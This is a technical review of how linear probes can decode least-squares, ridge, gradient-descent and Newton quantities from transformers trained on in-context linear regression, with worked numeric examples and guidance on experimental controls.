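# Probing in-context learners for regression weights and data moments: method, controls and limits

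## In-context regression and what a probe measures

In-context learning is prediction from examples in a model's input, while the model's parameters stay fixed. Given the line "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model can continue with "dog" without being retrained on that list. Most such models are transformers, neural networks that map one sequence of vectors to another through a stack of layers. How the layers turn the examples into a prediction is hard to study on language, because nobody can write down the correct procedure for translating French nouns and check the network against it.

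Linear regression can be solved by known procedures, so since 2022 researchers have trained small transformers from scratch on random regression problems, with no text, and searched their internal states for the intermediate values those procedures would compute. They usually use a probe, a separate small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the transformer's internal state. It is easy to infer too much from a successful probe, and much of the work is deciding what its success means.

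### A regression problem small enough to do by hand

Each regression task has a hidden weight vector w of d numbers. An input x is also a list of d numbers, and its label y is the inner product of w and x, sometimes with random noise added. For example, if d = 2 and w = (2, −1), the inputs x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (1, 1) have noiseless labels y1 = 2 and y2 = 1. The inputs, stacked as rows, form the design matrix X, and the labels form the vector y = (2, 1).

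Ordinary regression needs only two summaries of the data, however many examples there are. The moment vector X^T y is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, which here is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1). The moment matrix S = X^T X depends only on the inputs. It is the sum of each input's outer product with itself, and here it has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

Least squares picks the weight vector with the smallest total squared error on the examples, which is S^-1 X^T y. The inverse of S has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the answer is (3 − 1, −3 + 2) = (2, −1). This equals the true w because two independent, noise-free examples determine two unknowns. With only the first example, S has no inverse, and every vector of the form (2, anything) fits perfectly. The convention is then to take the shortest one, the minimum-norm solution (2, 0).

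| Quantity | After x1, y1 | After x2, y2 |
|---|---|---|
| Moment vector X^T y | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Moment matrix S | rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) | rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Least-squares weight vector | (2, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Its prediction for the query (2, 1) | 4 | 3 |

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on the squared length of the weight vector and returns (S + λI)^-1 X^T y, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 1, the small dataset gives the shrunken weights (1, 0). Shrinking adds error when the labels are exact but helps when they are noisy. If the true weights come from a Gaussian with variance τ² and the noise has variance σ², ridge with λ = σ²/τ² has the lowest expected squared error of any predictor. It approaches least squares as the noise vanishes.

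The moment vector X^T y is related to the weight vector w but distinct from it. When the input coordinates are independent with variance 1 and the number of examples n is large, S is close to n times the identity, so X^T y divided by n is a crude estimate of w. On the small dataset, this estimate is (1.5, 0.5), which is poor.

### From prompt to activations

The transformer's prompt is the sequence x1, y1, x2, y2 and so on, ending with a query input whose label is missing. A label is one number and an input is d numbers, so the two need a common format. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses vectors of length d + 1, with the label in the first slot and the input in the rest. The small dataset with the query (2, 1) then becomes the five vectors (0, 1, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1). Each occupies one position in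 the sequence. A linear layer maps each vector to a longer one, which the transformer's layers then process.

In each layer, attention lets each position take a weighted sum of vectors from other positions, with weights that depend on inner products between the vectors. A feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector already at that position, so information can reach later layers unchanged unless a layer overwrites it. An activation is the vector at one position after one layer. In the main model of Akyürek and colleagues, each activation has 512 numbers. A full prompt of 40 pairs fills 80 positions in each of 16 layers, which gives 1,280 activations that might encode a regression quantity.

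Attention in these models is causal, so a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At the position of y1, the network has only the first pair, so any weight vector there can at best be (2, 0). The vector (2, −1) cannot appear before the position of y2. Not all formats have a separate label position to inspect. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, puts an input and its label into a single position, with a zero in place of the query's label.

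### Training on many weight vectors

An untrained transformer cannot do in-context regression. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set out the training procedure that most later experiments follow. For every training prompt, they drew a new weight vector w and new inputs from a Gaussian, computed the labels, and trained the network with squared error to predict each input's label from the pairs before it. Each prompt therefore contains many regression problems with the same w and a growing number of examples. Over 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, the network was trained on about 32 million weight vectors.

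The model Garg and colleagues trained had 12 layers and took 20-dimensional inputs (d = 20). Its squared error, divided by d, was 0.02 after 20 examples, when least squares is already exact, and 0.0006 after 40. Memorizing the training weight vectors cannot explain this accuracy. Garg and colleagues computed that even the best match among all 32 million would leave an error of about 0.2. Another model, trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors, did about as well as the first, although its best match would leave an error near 0.5.

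Variety in training still matters a lot. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used d = 8 and noisy labels, drew the training weights from a fixed pool, and varied the pool's size. With up to about 64 vectors in the pool, the model behaved like an estimator that averages the pool's vectors, weighting each by how well it fits the examples, and it did badly on new vectors. Larger pools moved it towards ridge. They found a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 vectors. More training data from the same pool moved the model back towards the weighted average if the pool was below this threshold, and closer to ridge if it was above.

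If the training pool held only the weight vectors (2, −1) and (0, 3), the first label, 2 rather than 0, would identify the one in use. A probe could then recover the correct w from a model that had done no regression. Training on many weight vectors removes this shortcut. For this reason, "in-context learner" below means a model that also predicts well for weight vectors not used in training.

### A small model inside the large one

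Akyürek and colleagues proposed that such a learner encodes a smaller model in its activations and updates it as examples arrive. For the small dataset, this model would be a weight vector, equal to (2, 0) after the first pair and (2, −1) after the second. At the query position, the network would take the dot product of the updated vector and (2, 1) and output 3.

Some evidence for this comes from behaviour alone. Researchers can hold the examples fixed, vary the query, and fit a linear predictor to the model's outputs. The fitted weights are called the induced weight vector. If the model outputs 2 for the query (1, 0) and −1 for the query (0, 1), its induced weight vector is (2, −1). Akyürek and colleagues found that on noise-free data their model's induced weights were close to the least-squares weights, including the minimum-norm solution when there were too few examples to determine the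 weights uniquely. Garg and colleagues reached a similar result by differentiating the model's output with respect to the query.

But a model can act as if it had a weight vector without ever forming one. The loss during training depends only on predicted labels. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a transformer need not store w explicitly, and that the computation may be spread over many hidden coordinates. A very simple predictor shows how. Multiply the moment vector (3, 1) with the query (2, 1) and the result is 7. Now skip the moment vector: take the query's inner product with each example input, which gives 2 and 3, multiply by the labels 2 and 1, and add. That is 4 + 3 = 7 again. The outputs agree for every query and every dataset, yet only one of the two routes contains the vector (3, 1) at any point. (7 is a bad prediction, since the correct answer is 3,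 but the same ambiguity affects better predictors.)

*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) changes the task by requiring the transformer to output its estimate of w, so the estimate can be read directly. When a model outputs only labels, any estimate of w has to be looked for in its internal activations.

Hagiwara's experiments are a good reason to probe trained networks. Hagiwara first built by hand a two-layer transformer that computes least squares for one input variable, using a rescaling step called layer normalisation to divide by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara then trained the same architecture ten times. If a trained network divides in this way, the reciprocal of its rescaling factor should track the reciprocal of the input variance. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 in only two runs. Runs with nearly equal accuracy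 could have very different correlations; one had a correlation of 0.99 and a test error of 0.000109, while another had 0.35 and 0.000095. The measurement covers one layer and one position, so a low correlation does not rule out division elsewhere in the network. Still, the results show that a proof that a transformer can compute something in a particular way is weak evidence that a given trained transformer does so.

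### Probes, held-out error and R²

To fit a probe, a researcher runs the trained transformer on many prompts, records the activation at a chosen layer and position, and computes a target, such as the least-squares weight vector or X^T y, directly from each prompt's data. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the target from the activation, keeping the transformer's parameters frozen. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) describes the version for categorical targets, where a linear map of a single activation yields probabilities over possible answers. Regression targets are numbers, so here the probe minimises squared error.

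The useful measure of a probe is its held-out error, the error on prompts not used for fitting. These prompts should also have newly drawn weight vectors. Error on the fitting prompts is nearly useless because a probe with enough coefficients can fit anything. With 512-number activations, a linear probe has 513 coefficients for each coordinate of the target, so it could match the targets of 500 prompts exactly even if the activations were pure noise. A quantity is decodable from an activation if a probe predicts it with low held-out error.

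Whether a probe's squared error is low depends on how much the target varies. R² accounts for this by subtracting from 1 the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the target's mean. Suppose the first weight takes the values 2, 0, −1 and 3 on four held-out prompts. The mean is 1, and always guessing it gives a total squared error of 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A probe that predicts 1.5, 0.5, −1 and 2 has a total squared error of 1.5, so its R² is 0.85. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than the mean scores 0. On held-out data, a probe can do worse than the mean and score below 0.

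Raw errors for different targets are not comparable because the targets can have different variances. When two-dimensional inputs and weights all come from a standard Gaussian, each true weight has variance 1, but after two noise-free examples each coordinate of the moment vector has variance 10. A mean squared error of 0.1 then gives an R² of 0.90 for the weights and 0.99 for the moment vector.

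The meaning of R² also depends on the direction of the prediction. Hagiwara regressed parts of the network's output on statistics of the data, such as means and slopes, over 1,000 prompts, and got R² values between 0.957 and 0.99997. These values measure how much of that output the statistics account for. A linear probe goes the other way, predicting a statistic from the network's activations, and can score close to 1 even if the statistic makes up a tiny part of the activation and the rest is unrelated to it.

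### Four claims that a good probe score can suggest

Zhao, writing in July 2026, still lists it as an open problem whether interpretability methods can certify an in-context algorithm inside a model. Part of the difficulty is that a high R² tends to carry several claims at once:

1. The quantity is decodable from the activations.
2. The transformer computed it, and the probe did not.
3. Its presence favours one regression algorithm over the others.
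4. The transformer uses it to make its prediction.

A high held-out score shows only that a probe can decode a quantity from the activations, not that the transformer computed it. Suppose an activation stores the products y1·x1 = (2, 0) and y2·x2 = (1, 1) separately. A linear probe can add them and return the moment vector (3, 1), even if the transformer never computed that sum. A more flexible probe could do the whole regression itself from copies of the raw examples. Akyürek and colleagues ran a control experiment because their probes for the moment vector and the least-squares weights might also have been doing some of the computation themselves.

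Suppose instead that the transformer did compute (2, −1). It could have done so by inverting S or by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it until the error stops falling. Both procedures also use the moment vector, so finding (3, 1) in an early layer and (2, −1) in a late one is compatible with either. Telling them apart requires a quantity that only one of them produces.

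A network can also compute a quantity without using it. It could form the weight vector at one position and still get its prediction from similarities between the query and the examples, as in the second route to 7 above. Decoding can't show whether the network uses the weight vector, because decoding doesn't change the network's computation. An intervention can test this by editing the activation so that the encoded weight vector becomes (1, 0) instead of (2, −1), running the remaining layers, and checking whether the prediction for (2, 1) moves from 3 to 2.

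## Choosing what to decode: the quantities each algorithm would produce

The best targets for a probe are quantities that only one candidate algorithm produces. Choosing them starts with each algorithm's update rule, the numbers it carries from step to step, and the places where a transformer could store those numbers. For several regression algorithms, researchers have written down transformer parameters that carry out the algorithm. A trained transformer may work differently, but researchers can use these constructions to predict what a probe would find in a network that worked this way. The predicted quantity is often not the one in the textbook formula.

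### Gradient descent

Gradient descent, usually started from w = 0, repeats the update

w ← w + η(X^T y − S w),

where η is the step size. The bracket shrinks to zero as w approaches a least-squares solution. Take the small dataset again, with x1 = (1, 0), y1 = 2, x2 = (1, 1) and y2 = 1, so that X^T y = (3, 1). With η = 0.3, the first step from zero gives 0.3·(3, 1) = (0.9, 0.3). Multiplying this by S gives (2.1, 1.2), so the bracket is now (0.9, −0.2), and the second step gives (1.17, 0.24).

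The first gradient descent step from zero weights gives the estimate η X^T y. A linear probe learns its own scale, so it cannot distinguish this estimate from the moment vector X^T y. If a probe finds this vector in an early layer, the researcher can call it either a data summary or a rough weight vector, because the activations support both readings equally.

Transformers can run gradient descent in at least two ways, and a probe would give very different results for each. The construction by Akyürek and colleagues takes a step on one example at a time, adding η(y_i − w·x_i)x_i to w (their version also allows a ridge penalty). It copies x_i to the position of its label, computes the prediction error there, multiplies the error by x_i, and writes the new weight vector into d entries of the activation. Attention then copies these entries to the next input's position, where a dot product gives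 the prediction. On the small dataset with η = 0.3, the stored vector would be (0.6, 0) after the first pair and (0.72, 0.12) after the second. The activation's width needs to grow only in proportion to d, and a linear probe would recover w exactly.

The other way never represents w explicitly. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) builds it from a single layer of linear attention, which uses the inner products between vectors directly as attention weights. (Standard attention first applies a softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to one.) Each position holds an input and its label. The squared error depends on w only through the differences between labels and predictions, so instead of updating w, the layer can subtract from each label the change that the update would make to its prediction.

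After the first step on the small dataset, the weight vector would be (0.9, 0.3), which predicts 0.9 for x1 and 1.2 for x2. The layer subtracts these predictions from the labels, changing them from 2 and 1 to 1.1 and −0.2. The query (2, 1) starts with a label of 0. Attention weights the original example labels by the query's inner products with the examples, which gives 7 as before, and scales the sum by −0.3. This changes the query's label to −2.1, and a sign flip at the output turns it into the prediction 2.1. A second layer does the same with the updated example labels and moves the query's label to −2.58, which is minus the dot product of the new weight vector, (1.17, 0.24), and the query.

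The computation is gradient descent, and its predictions are those of the weight vectors (0.9, 0.3) and (1.17, 0.24), but neither vector appears at any position. The natural targets for a probe are the remaining labels, one number per example. This possibility matters because when von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, its parameters matched their construction up to a rescaling.

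### The weight vector that every linear transformer has

The same bookkeeping applies to any stack of linear attention layers without feed-forward networks or layer normalisation. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024) proved in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* that each layer of such a network "maintains a weight vector" for a regression problem. After any layer, there are a number a and a vector w, the same for all positions, such that the label entry of example i equals a·y_i − w·x_i and the query's entry equals −w·x_query. The theorem does not guarantee that a probe will find w.

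After two gradient steps on the small dataset, a is 1 and w is (1.17, 0.24), so the label entries are 0.83 and −0.41 and the entry for the query (2, 1) is −2.58. One can solve for w from the original inputs and enough of the label entries, but a single activation gives only one equation in d unknowns.

The theorem also covers every setting of the parameters, including random ones, so even a linear transformer that predicts terribly has a w at each layer. The existence of w is therefore no evidence that training found a regression algorithm. How w changes from layer to layer is more informative. Vladymyrov and colleagues showed that when the attention matrices are diagonal, this change resembles gradient descent with momentum. This adds a second candidate target, a vector u that accumulates past gradients. The network stores u in the input entries of example i, as y_i·u added to a transformed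 copy of x_i.

A more restricted setting gives a simpler rule. In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fixed most entries of the attention matrices at zero and proved that each layer then takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix A multiplies the gradient before the step. A well-chosen A speeds up convergence by compensating for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. *Context Collapse* (2026) restates the result for sparse linear transformers of this kind.

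The matrix A is part of the trained parameters, so it is the same for every prompt. For a single layer and Gaussian inputs, Ahn and colleagues derived the best one. It keeps the principal directions of the input distribution and multiplies the gradient along direction i by

1 / ((n + 1)λ_i/n + (λ_1 + … + λ_d)/n),

where λ_i is the input variance in that direction and the gradient is an average over the n examples. With many examples this is close to the inverse of the input covariance. With 40 examples of 20 independent inputs, each with variance 1, the factor is 1/1.525, or about 0.66, in every direction. A network of this kind corrects for the covariance of its inputs without computing S from the prompt at all.

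### Ridge regression by updating an inverse

Ridge regression needs the inverse of S + λI. A transformer has no layer that inverts matrices, but it doesn't need one, because the Sherman–Morrison formula updates an existing inverse when a new example arrives. If R is the current inverse and x the new input, the update is

R ← R − (R x)(R x)^T / (1 + x·R x),

starting from R = I/λ. With λ = 1, R starts as the identity. After x1 its rows are (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and after x2 they are (0.4, −0.2) and (−0.2, 0.6). Multiplying the last matrix by X^T y = (3, 1) gives the ridge weights (1, 0).

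The ridge weights after the first pair alone are also (1, 0). These weights predict 1 for x2, which matches the second label, so the second example does not change them. The inverse R still changes because it depends only on the inputs, so on this prompt R can distinguish one processed example from two, but w cannot.

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a fixed number of transformer layers can carry out one such update. Their construction stores R in the activation as d² separate entries and uses 3d² + 5d + 3 entries in total, including scratch space for intermediate products, or 1,303 for d = 20. It never stores S. Because S is a nonlinear function of R, its regularised inverse, a linear probe trained on S could do badly on this network even though the network holds all the information in S.

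### Iterative Newton

Iterative Newton also approximates an inverse, but by refining one guess M for the whole dataset:

M ← 2M − M S M, with w = M X^T y.

The rule is easiest to follow with plain numbers. To approximate 1/4, we can start from m = 0.2, where 4m = 0.8 falls short of 1 by 0.2. The update gives 2·0.2 − 4·0.2² = 0.24, and 4·0.24 = 0.96 falls short of 1 by 0.04, the square of 0.2. Each update squares the gap, so the gap shrinks slowly when it is close to 1 and very quickly once it is small.

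On the small dataset, a suitable start is M = 0.1·S, with rows (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1). It gives w = (0.7, 0.4). One update changes the rows of M to (0.27, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.15) and the weights to (0.93, 0.51). Gradient descent and iterative Newton then take quite different paths:

| Estimate of w | Gradient descent, η = 0.3 | Iterative Newton from M = 0.1·S |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.4) |
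| Second | (1.17, 0.24) | (0.93, 0.51) |
| Third | (1.30, 0.12) | (1.05, 0.52) |
| Limit | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Updates until w is within 0.01 of the limit | 44 | 9 |

Newton's method looks worse at first, and its second weight moves away from −1. But its distance from the limit is 0.04 after eight updates, 0.001 after nine and less than a millionth after ten. In general, the number of gradient steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number of S, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue, while the number of Newton updates needed grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. The condition number is 6.9 for the small dataset.

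Both methods end at (2, −1), so a researcher who decodes the least-squares weights from a late layer can't tell which one the network ran.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a construction for iterative Newton in which position t holds the vectors x_t and M x_t, and no position holds M or S. To update these vectors, the layer needs M S M x_t. Since S is a sum of outer products, this equals the sum over all examples j of M x_j multiplied by the number x_t·(M x_j), and attention computes sums of this form.

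In the small dataset, the positions start with M x1 = (0.2, 0.1) and M x2 = (0.3, 0.2). For the first example, the inner products of x1 with these vectors are 0.2 and 0.3, so attention returns 0.2·(0.2, 0.1) + 0.3·(0.3, 0.2) = (0.13, 0.08). Doubling (0.2, 0.1) and subtracting this gives (0.27, 0.12), which is the updated M times x1. The update uses S without representing it explicitly, so a probe has no S to decode.

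The network computes the weight vector w only after the k updates to M. It multiplies each M x_j by its label, adds the products to get w, copies w to the query's position and takes the dot product with the query. The construction needs k + 8 layers, including three to set up the starting M and five to read out the prediction. It also uses attention without the causal restriction and with a different nonlinearity in place of softmax, so we shouldn't expect a standard network to implement it exactly. A 12-layer network would have room for four updates, but the 12-layer model that Fu and colleagues trained predicted as well as about 21 updates would.

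A gradient method can also converge about as fast as Newton's method. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their deeper linear transformers beat plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant, GD++, in which each layer also replaces every input x by (I − γS)x for some number γ. With γ = 0.1, x1 becomes (0.8, −0.1) and x2 becomes (0.7, 0.8). The condition number of the inputs' moment matrix falls from 6.9 to 4.0, so gradient descent converges faster on the new inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues later proved that GD++ with well-chosen settings needs only about as many steps as Newton's method, so fast convergence doesn't rule out a method built from gradient steps. GD++ also suggests another probing target, S x_t at each position.

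### Predicting without a weight vector

A network could also solve least squares exactly without a weight vector, and without gradient steps. The least-squares prediction for a query is usually written as the dot product of the query and S^-1 X^T y. When there are no more examples than dimensions and the inputs are linearly independent, the same number equals

y^T (X X^T)^-1 X x_query.

The n by n matrix X X^T contains the inner products between the example inputs. For the small dataset, its rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The query (1, 1) has inner products 1 and 2 with the examples. Multiplying (1, 2) by the inverse gives (0, 1), whose dot product with the labels (2, 1) is 1. The weight vector (2, −1) gives the same prediction, 2 − 1 = 1.

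The intermediate vector (0, 1) gives the proportions of x1 and x2 that make up the query, which here is x2 itself. The prediction combines the labels in the same proportions. For the query (2, 1), which is x1 + x2, the proportions are (1, 1) and the prediction is 2 + 1 = 3. A network that worked this way would hold inner products and mixing proportions, which depend on the query, but no vector of d weights. Fitting its induced weight vector from many queries would still give (2, −1).

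An algorithm can also apply the inverse to the query first. With λ = 1, multiplying (S + λI)^-1 by the query (2, 1) gives (0.6, 0.2), and the dot product of this with the moment vector X^T y = (3, 1) is 2, the ridge prediction. The moment vector could then be present in the model, but the ridge weights (1, 0) would not be. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proved that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate (S + λI)^-1 x_t at every position t at once, with an error that shrinks as layers are added. They studied a related task, predicting the next state of a linear dynamical system, and found that linear probes for these transformed inputs became more accurate with depth.

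Some descriptions of in-context learning involve weights that change with the prompt. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) rewrites the effect of the context on a transformer block as a rank-1 change (the outer product of two vectors) to the block's weight matrices, together with a change to its biases. The rewriting is exact, but it only describes the block's output. The actual parameters stay fixed, and the network need not store the changed ones as an activation.

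If a probe for w fails, the model may still be computing least squares. The failure is evidence against constructions that write w at the probed position, such as the one-example gradient steps of Akyürek and colleagues, but not against those that update or mix labels.

### Why a failed probe for S is weak evidence

The moment matrix S is an obvious candidate, since it appears in the formulas for least squares, ridge and both iterative methods. It is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 210 for d = 20. Even if a probe fails to recover these entries from any activation, the network could still be using second moments, and the constructions show several ways it could do so.

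| Construction | What one position holds | Numbers for d = 20, without scratch space |
|---|---|---|
| One-example gradient steps (Akyürek and colleagues) | the weight vector w | 20 |
| Gradient steps on the labels (von Oswald and colleagues) | an input and its remaining label | 21 |
| Sherman–Morrison ridge (Akyürek and colleagues) | the inverse R | 400 |
| Iterative Newton (Fu and colleagues) | x_t and M x_t | 40 |

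None of the four stores S. The ridge construction stores an inverse instead, and the Newton construction uses S only through sums over positions. Ahn and colleagues' network has a fixed estimate of the inverse covariance in its parameters, which a probe on activations does not read. The mesa-layer, a kind of attention layer introduced by von Oswald and colleagues in 2023, runs the Sherman–Morrison update as it moves along the sequence. It keeps the full inverse R in its internal running state and outputs only the result of applying R to a vector, so a probe on the activations between layers would have access only to that result.

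Experiments with narrow networks show that the task does not require storing S in one place. Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models of different widths on problems with d = 20. Models with activations of 32 or 64 numbers matched least squares, and smaller ones failed. For standard Gaussian inputs the 210 entries of S are uncorrelated, and a linear map of 64 numbers can account for at most 64 uncorrelated quantities. A linear probe on a width-64 activation could therefore reach an average R² of at most 64/210, or 0.30, even if the whole activation were used to store entries of S. At width 32 the limit is 0.15. A nonlinear probe could do better only if the network packed several entries into one number, which would be surprising when simpler options are available.

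Akyürek and colleagues saw the same thing in smaller problems. Their models came close to ridge-like solutions with a width of 16 for d = 8 and 32 for d = 16, although S has 36 and 136 distinct entries in those cases. They concluded that trained networks use activations more efficiently than the construction in their paper, which needs d² entries for the inverse. The Newton construction doesn't quite fit the evidence either, because x_t and M x_t take 40 entries for d = 20, and a width of 32 was enough.

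A wide network may still store S, since the results for narrow networks don't rule it out. If a probe for S fails on a network of width 512, that rules out little more than a linear copy of S at the probed position. Better targets for testing whether a network uses second moments are vectors with d entries, such as S x_t, M x_t or (S + λI)^-1 x_t, where x_t is the input at the probed position. These fit into narrow activations, and the constructions predict where they should be. However, M depends on the starting point and the number of updates, so the researcher has to try a family of targets and account for the number of tries.

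### Prompts on which the candidates differ

Most of these targets nearly coincide on easy prompts, which have many examples, independent inputs of equal variance and no noise. S is then close to n times the identity, so the moment vector, every gradient estimate, every Newton estimate, the ridge weights and the true weights all point in almost the same direction, and a probe that decodes one of them will decode the others. Choosing a target therefore partly involves choosing prompts on which the targets differ. The correlation across prompts between X^T y and w also matters for controls.

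With fewer examples than dimensions, the prompt does not contain enough information to determine the true weights. After the first pair of the small dataset, for example, the prompt contains no information about the second true weight. For Gaussian weights and noiseless labels, n examples in d dimensions determine on average a share n/d of the true vector's variance. With 10 examples and d = 20, no probe can have an expected R² above 0.5 for the true weights, however good the network is, while an R² of 1 is possible for the least-squares weights. A researcher who probes for the true weights here may mistake missing information in the prompt for a failure of the network.

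But the algorithms are harder to tell apart with very few examples. After one example, the moment vector, the gradient and Newton estimates, the ridge weights and the least-squares weights are all multiples of x1 and differ only in length.

Label noise makes the optimal ridge weights differ from the least-squares weights, but a linear probe can't always distinguish the two. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the spread of the true weights for d = 8, and in each case the theoretically optimal ridge penalty best matched the model's predictions. The ridge weights are therefore the right target for a model trained on noisy labels. However, when S is close to n times the identity and the true weights have variance 1, the optimal ridge weights are roughly n/(n + σ²) times the least-squares weights. If the noise variance σ² and the number of examples n are the same in every prompt, this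 factor is constant, and a linear probe absorbs it with no loss of R².

Varying the noise from prompt to prompt removes the problem. With 20 examples, the factor is about 0.95 when σ = 1 and 0.44 when σ = 5, so no single constant fits both. Vladymyrov and colleagues trained linear transformers on problems of this type, with 20 examples and d = 10. Networks restricted to GD++ did about as well as ridge regression with one fixed penalty. Less restricted networks with at least five layers matched or beat a tuned ridge regression that estimates the noise in each prompt. To adjust to the noise, a network needs some measure of it. Their analysis suggests the sum of squared labels, because a layer can shrink every label by an amount that depends on this sum. The sum is easy to probe for because it is a single number, and plain gradient descent doesn't use it.

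The iterative methods produce very different estimates when the inputs have very unequal variances. Suppose the inputs are (10, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 10 and 1, so the true weights are (1, 1), S has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the condition number is 100. Gradient descent with step size 0.01 gets the first weight right in one step but approaches the second slowly, reaching only (1, 0.15) after 16 steps. Newton's method from M = 0.0001·S starts with a second weight of 0.0001 but reaches (1, 0.999) after 16 updates.

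Fu and colleagues trained a model on inputs with the same condition number, with variance 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, and the model performed about as well as Newton after 21 updates. They also drew new directions for every prompt. No fixed preconditioner stored in the parameters can undo a covariance that changes each time, so a network that copes with such prompts has to get information about the covariance from the inputs. A probe for S x_t or M x_t is therefore more likely to succeed on these prompts than on prompts with one fixed covariance.

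The intermediate estimates remain the most specific targets, but even they can be decoded from a network that runs a different algorithm. Newton's first estimate on the small dataset, (0.7, 0.4), is 0.1·S X^T y, where S X^T y = (7, 4). This vector is not one of gradient descent's estimates, but twice gradient descent's first estimate minus its second is (1.8, 0.6) − (1.17, 0.24) = (0.63, 0.36), which is 0.09·(7, 4). With the same step size, this combination equals 0.09·S X^T y for every prompt. If a network runs gradient descent and its activations still contain both estimates, a linear probe can therefore recover Newton's first estimate with an R² of 1, even though the network has not computed any part of Newton's method.

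The powers of S in each estimate explain why this happens and how to avoid it. The k-th gradient descent estimate is a combination of X^T y, S X^T y and so on up to S^(k−1) X^T y, with the same coefficients for every prompt. In Newton's method, the highest power roughly doubles with each update, going from S to S³, S⁷ and then S¹⁵, each multiplied by X^T y. Gradient descent reaches S¹⁵ X^T y only at its sixteenth step, so a 12-layer network that took one plain gradient step per layer would not get that far. Newton's estimate after three updates is therefore a much better target than its first estimate for telling the two methods apart, provided the inputs are uneven enough that S¹⁵ X^T y is not a near-copy of X^T y.

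## Collecting activations and fitting the readout

Once a researcher has chosen a target, the probing experiment is simple. In *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, for example, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer with 256-dimensional activations on prompts of 41 input-label pairs. Each label was a linear function of a fixed nonlinear transformation of the input, and they wanted to know where the transformer computed this transformation. They ran the model on 2,560 new prompts, set 256 aside for testing and fitted probes on the other 2,304 by ordinary least squares. Each layer and each type of position had its own probe. They did all of this three times and averaged the errors.

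Nearly every step in collecting activations and fitting the readout involves a choice, and some choices let the probe itself compute quantities that the researcher may later attribute to the transformer.

### Prompts and targets

The prompts should come from the training distribution, with new weight vectors. Attention is causal, so the activation at y_n depends only on the first n pairs, and one prompt of 40 pairs provides activations for every number of examples n from 1 to 40. The researcher should note whether each activation comes from before or after layer normalisation. Normalisation divides by a different number for each prompt, so a quantity that is linear in the activations before it may not be exactly linear in them afterwards.

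The researcher has to split the data into fitting and test sets by prompt, never by position. With d = 20, noise-free labels, and inputs and weights from a standard Gaussian, each coordinate of the moment vector after 20 examples has a correlation of 0.99 with its value after 21. If one of these vectors is in the fitting set and the other is in the test set, a flexible probe can score well by recognising the prompt.

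The target should be computed at high numerical precision from the same numbers the transformer received. With noisy labels, least-squares weights have infinite variance when n is d − 1, d or d + 1, because some prompts have nearly dependent inputs. A few extreme prompts then dominate both the fit and the score, a problem that ridge weights don't have.

Dividing the target X^T y by n matters only when one probe covers every n. At a fixed n, it does not change the R² of ordinary least squares, because the probe learns its own scale. In the setting above, each coordinate of X^T y has variance n² + n(d + 1), which grows from 22 at n = 1 to 2,440 at n = 40, so squared error mostly reflects the long prompts. Dividing by n reverses the imbalance, with a variance of 22 at n = 1 and 1.5 at n = 40. When n varies, an affine probe also cannot convert one target into the other, because it cannot multiply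 by n. Softmax attention computes averages, so X^T y divided by n is the more natural guess for what a transformer would represent. To give every n equal weight, the researcher can divide each target by its standard deviation at that n.

Guo and colleagues normalise the error by dividing the mean squared error by the mean square of the target, which gives 1 − R² if the target averages zero. But with 20 standard Gaussian inputs, the diagonal entries of the moment matrix S have mean 20 and variance 40, so a probe that always guesses 20 has a normalised error of 0.09, which looks excellent, even though its R² is 0.

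### Label position or query position

At the position of y_n, the transformer has received all n pairs but not the query. Anything a probe decodes there is therefore the same for every query, as a weight vector or data summary should be. Akyürek and colleagues found that with up to d examples their probes relied mainly on this position.

Probing the query position has an advantage because the transformer makes its prediction there. Guo and colleagues argue that the weight estimate for predicting y_i is most likely at x_i, because only that position has access to both the earlier pairs and the current input. If they are right, a probe at the label position could fail even though the transformer forms a weight vector one position later. But the query position also holds the query and whatever the transformer has computed from it, which leaves less room for a clean copy of w.

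Probing both the label and input positions gives the most information, because the order in which a quantity appears at them can match or contradict a construction. The gradient descent construction from the previous section writes the weight vector at a label position and then copies it to the next input's position, so a probe should succeed at the label position first.

The final layer's output at a label position y_n does not affect the training loss, because the loss depends only on outputs at input positions and no later layer uses the activation at y_n. A low R² there is therefore not evidence that the model failed to compute the probed quantity. The last activation at y_n that can affect a prediction is the one entering the final layer.

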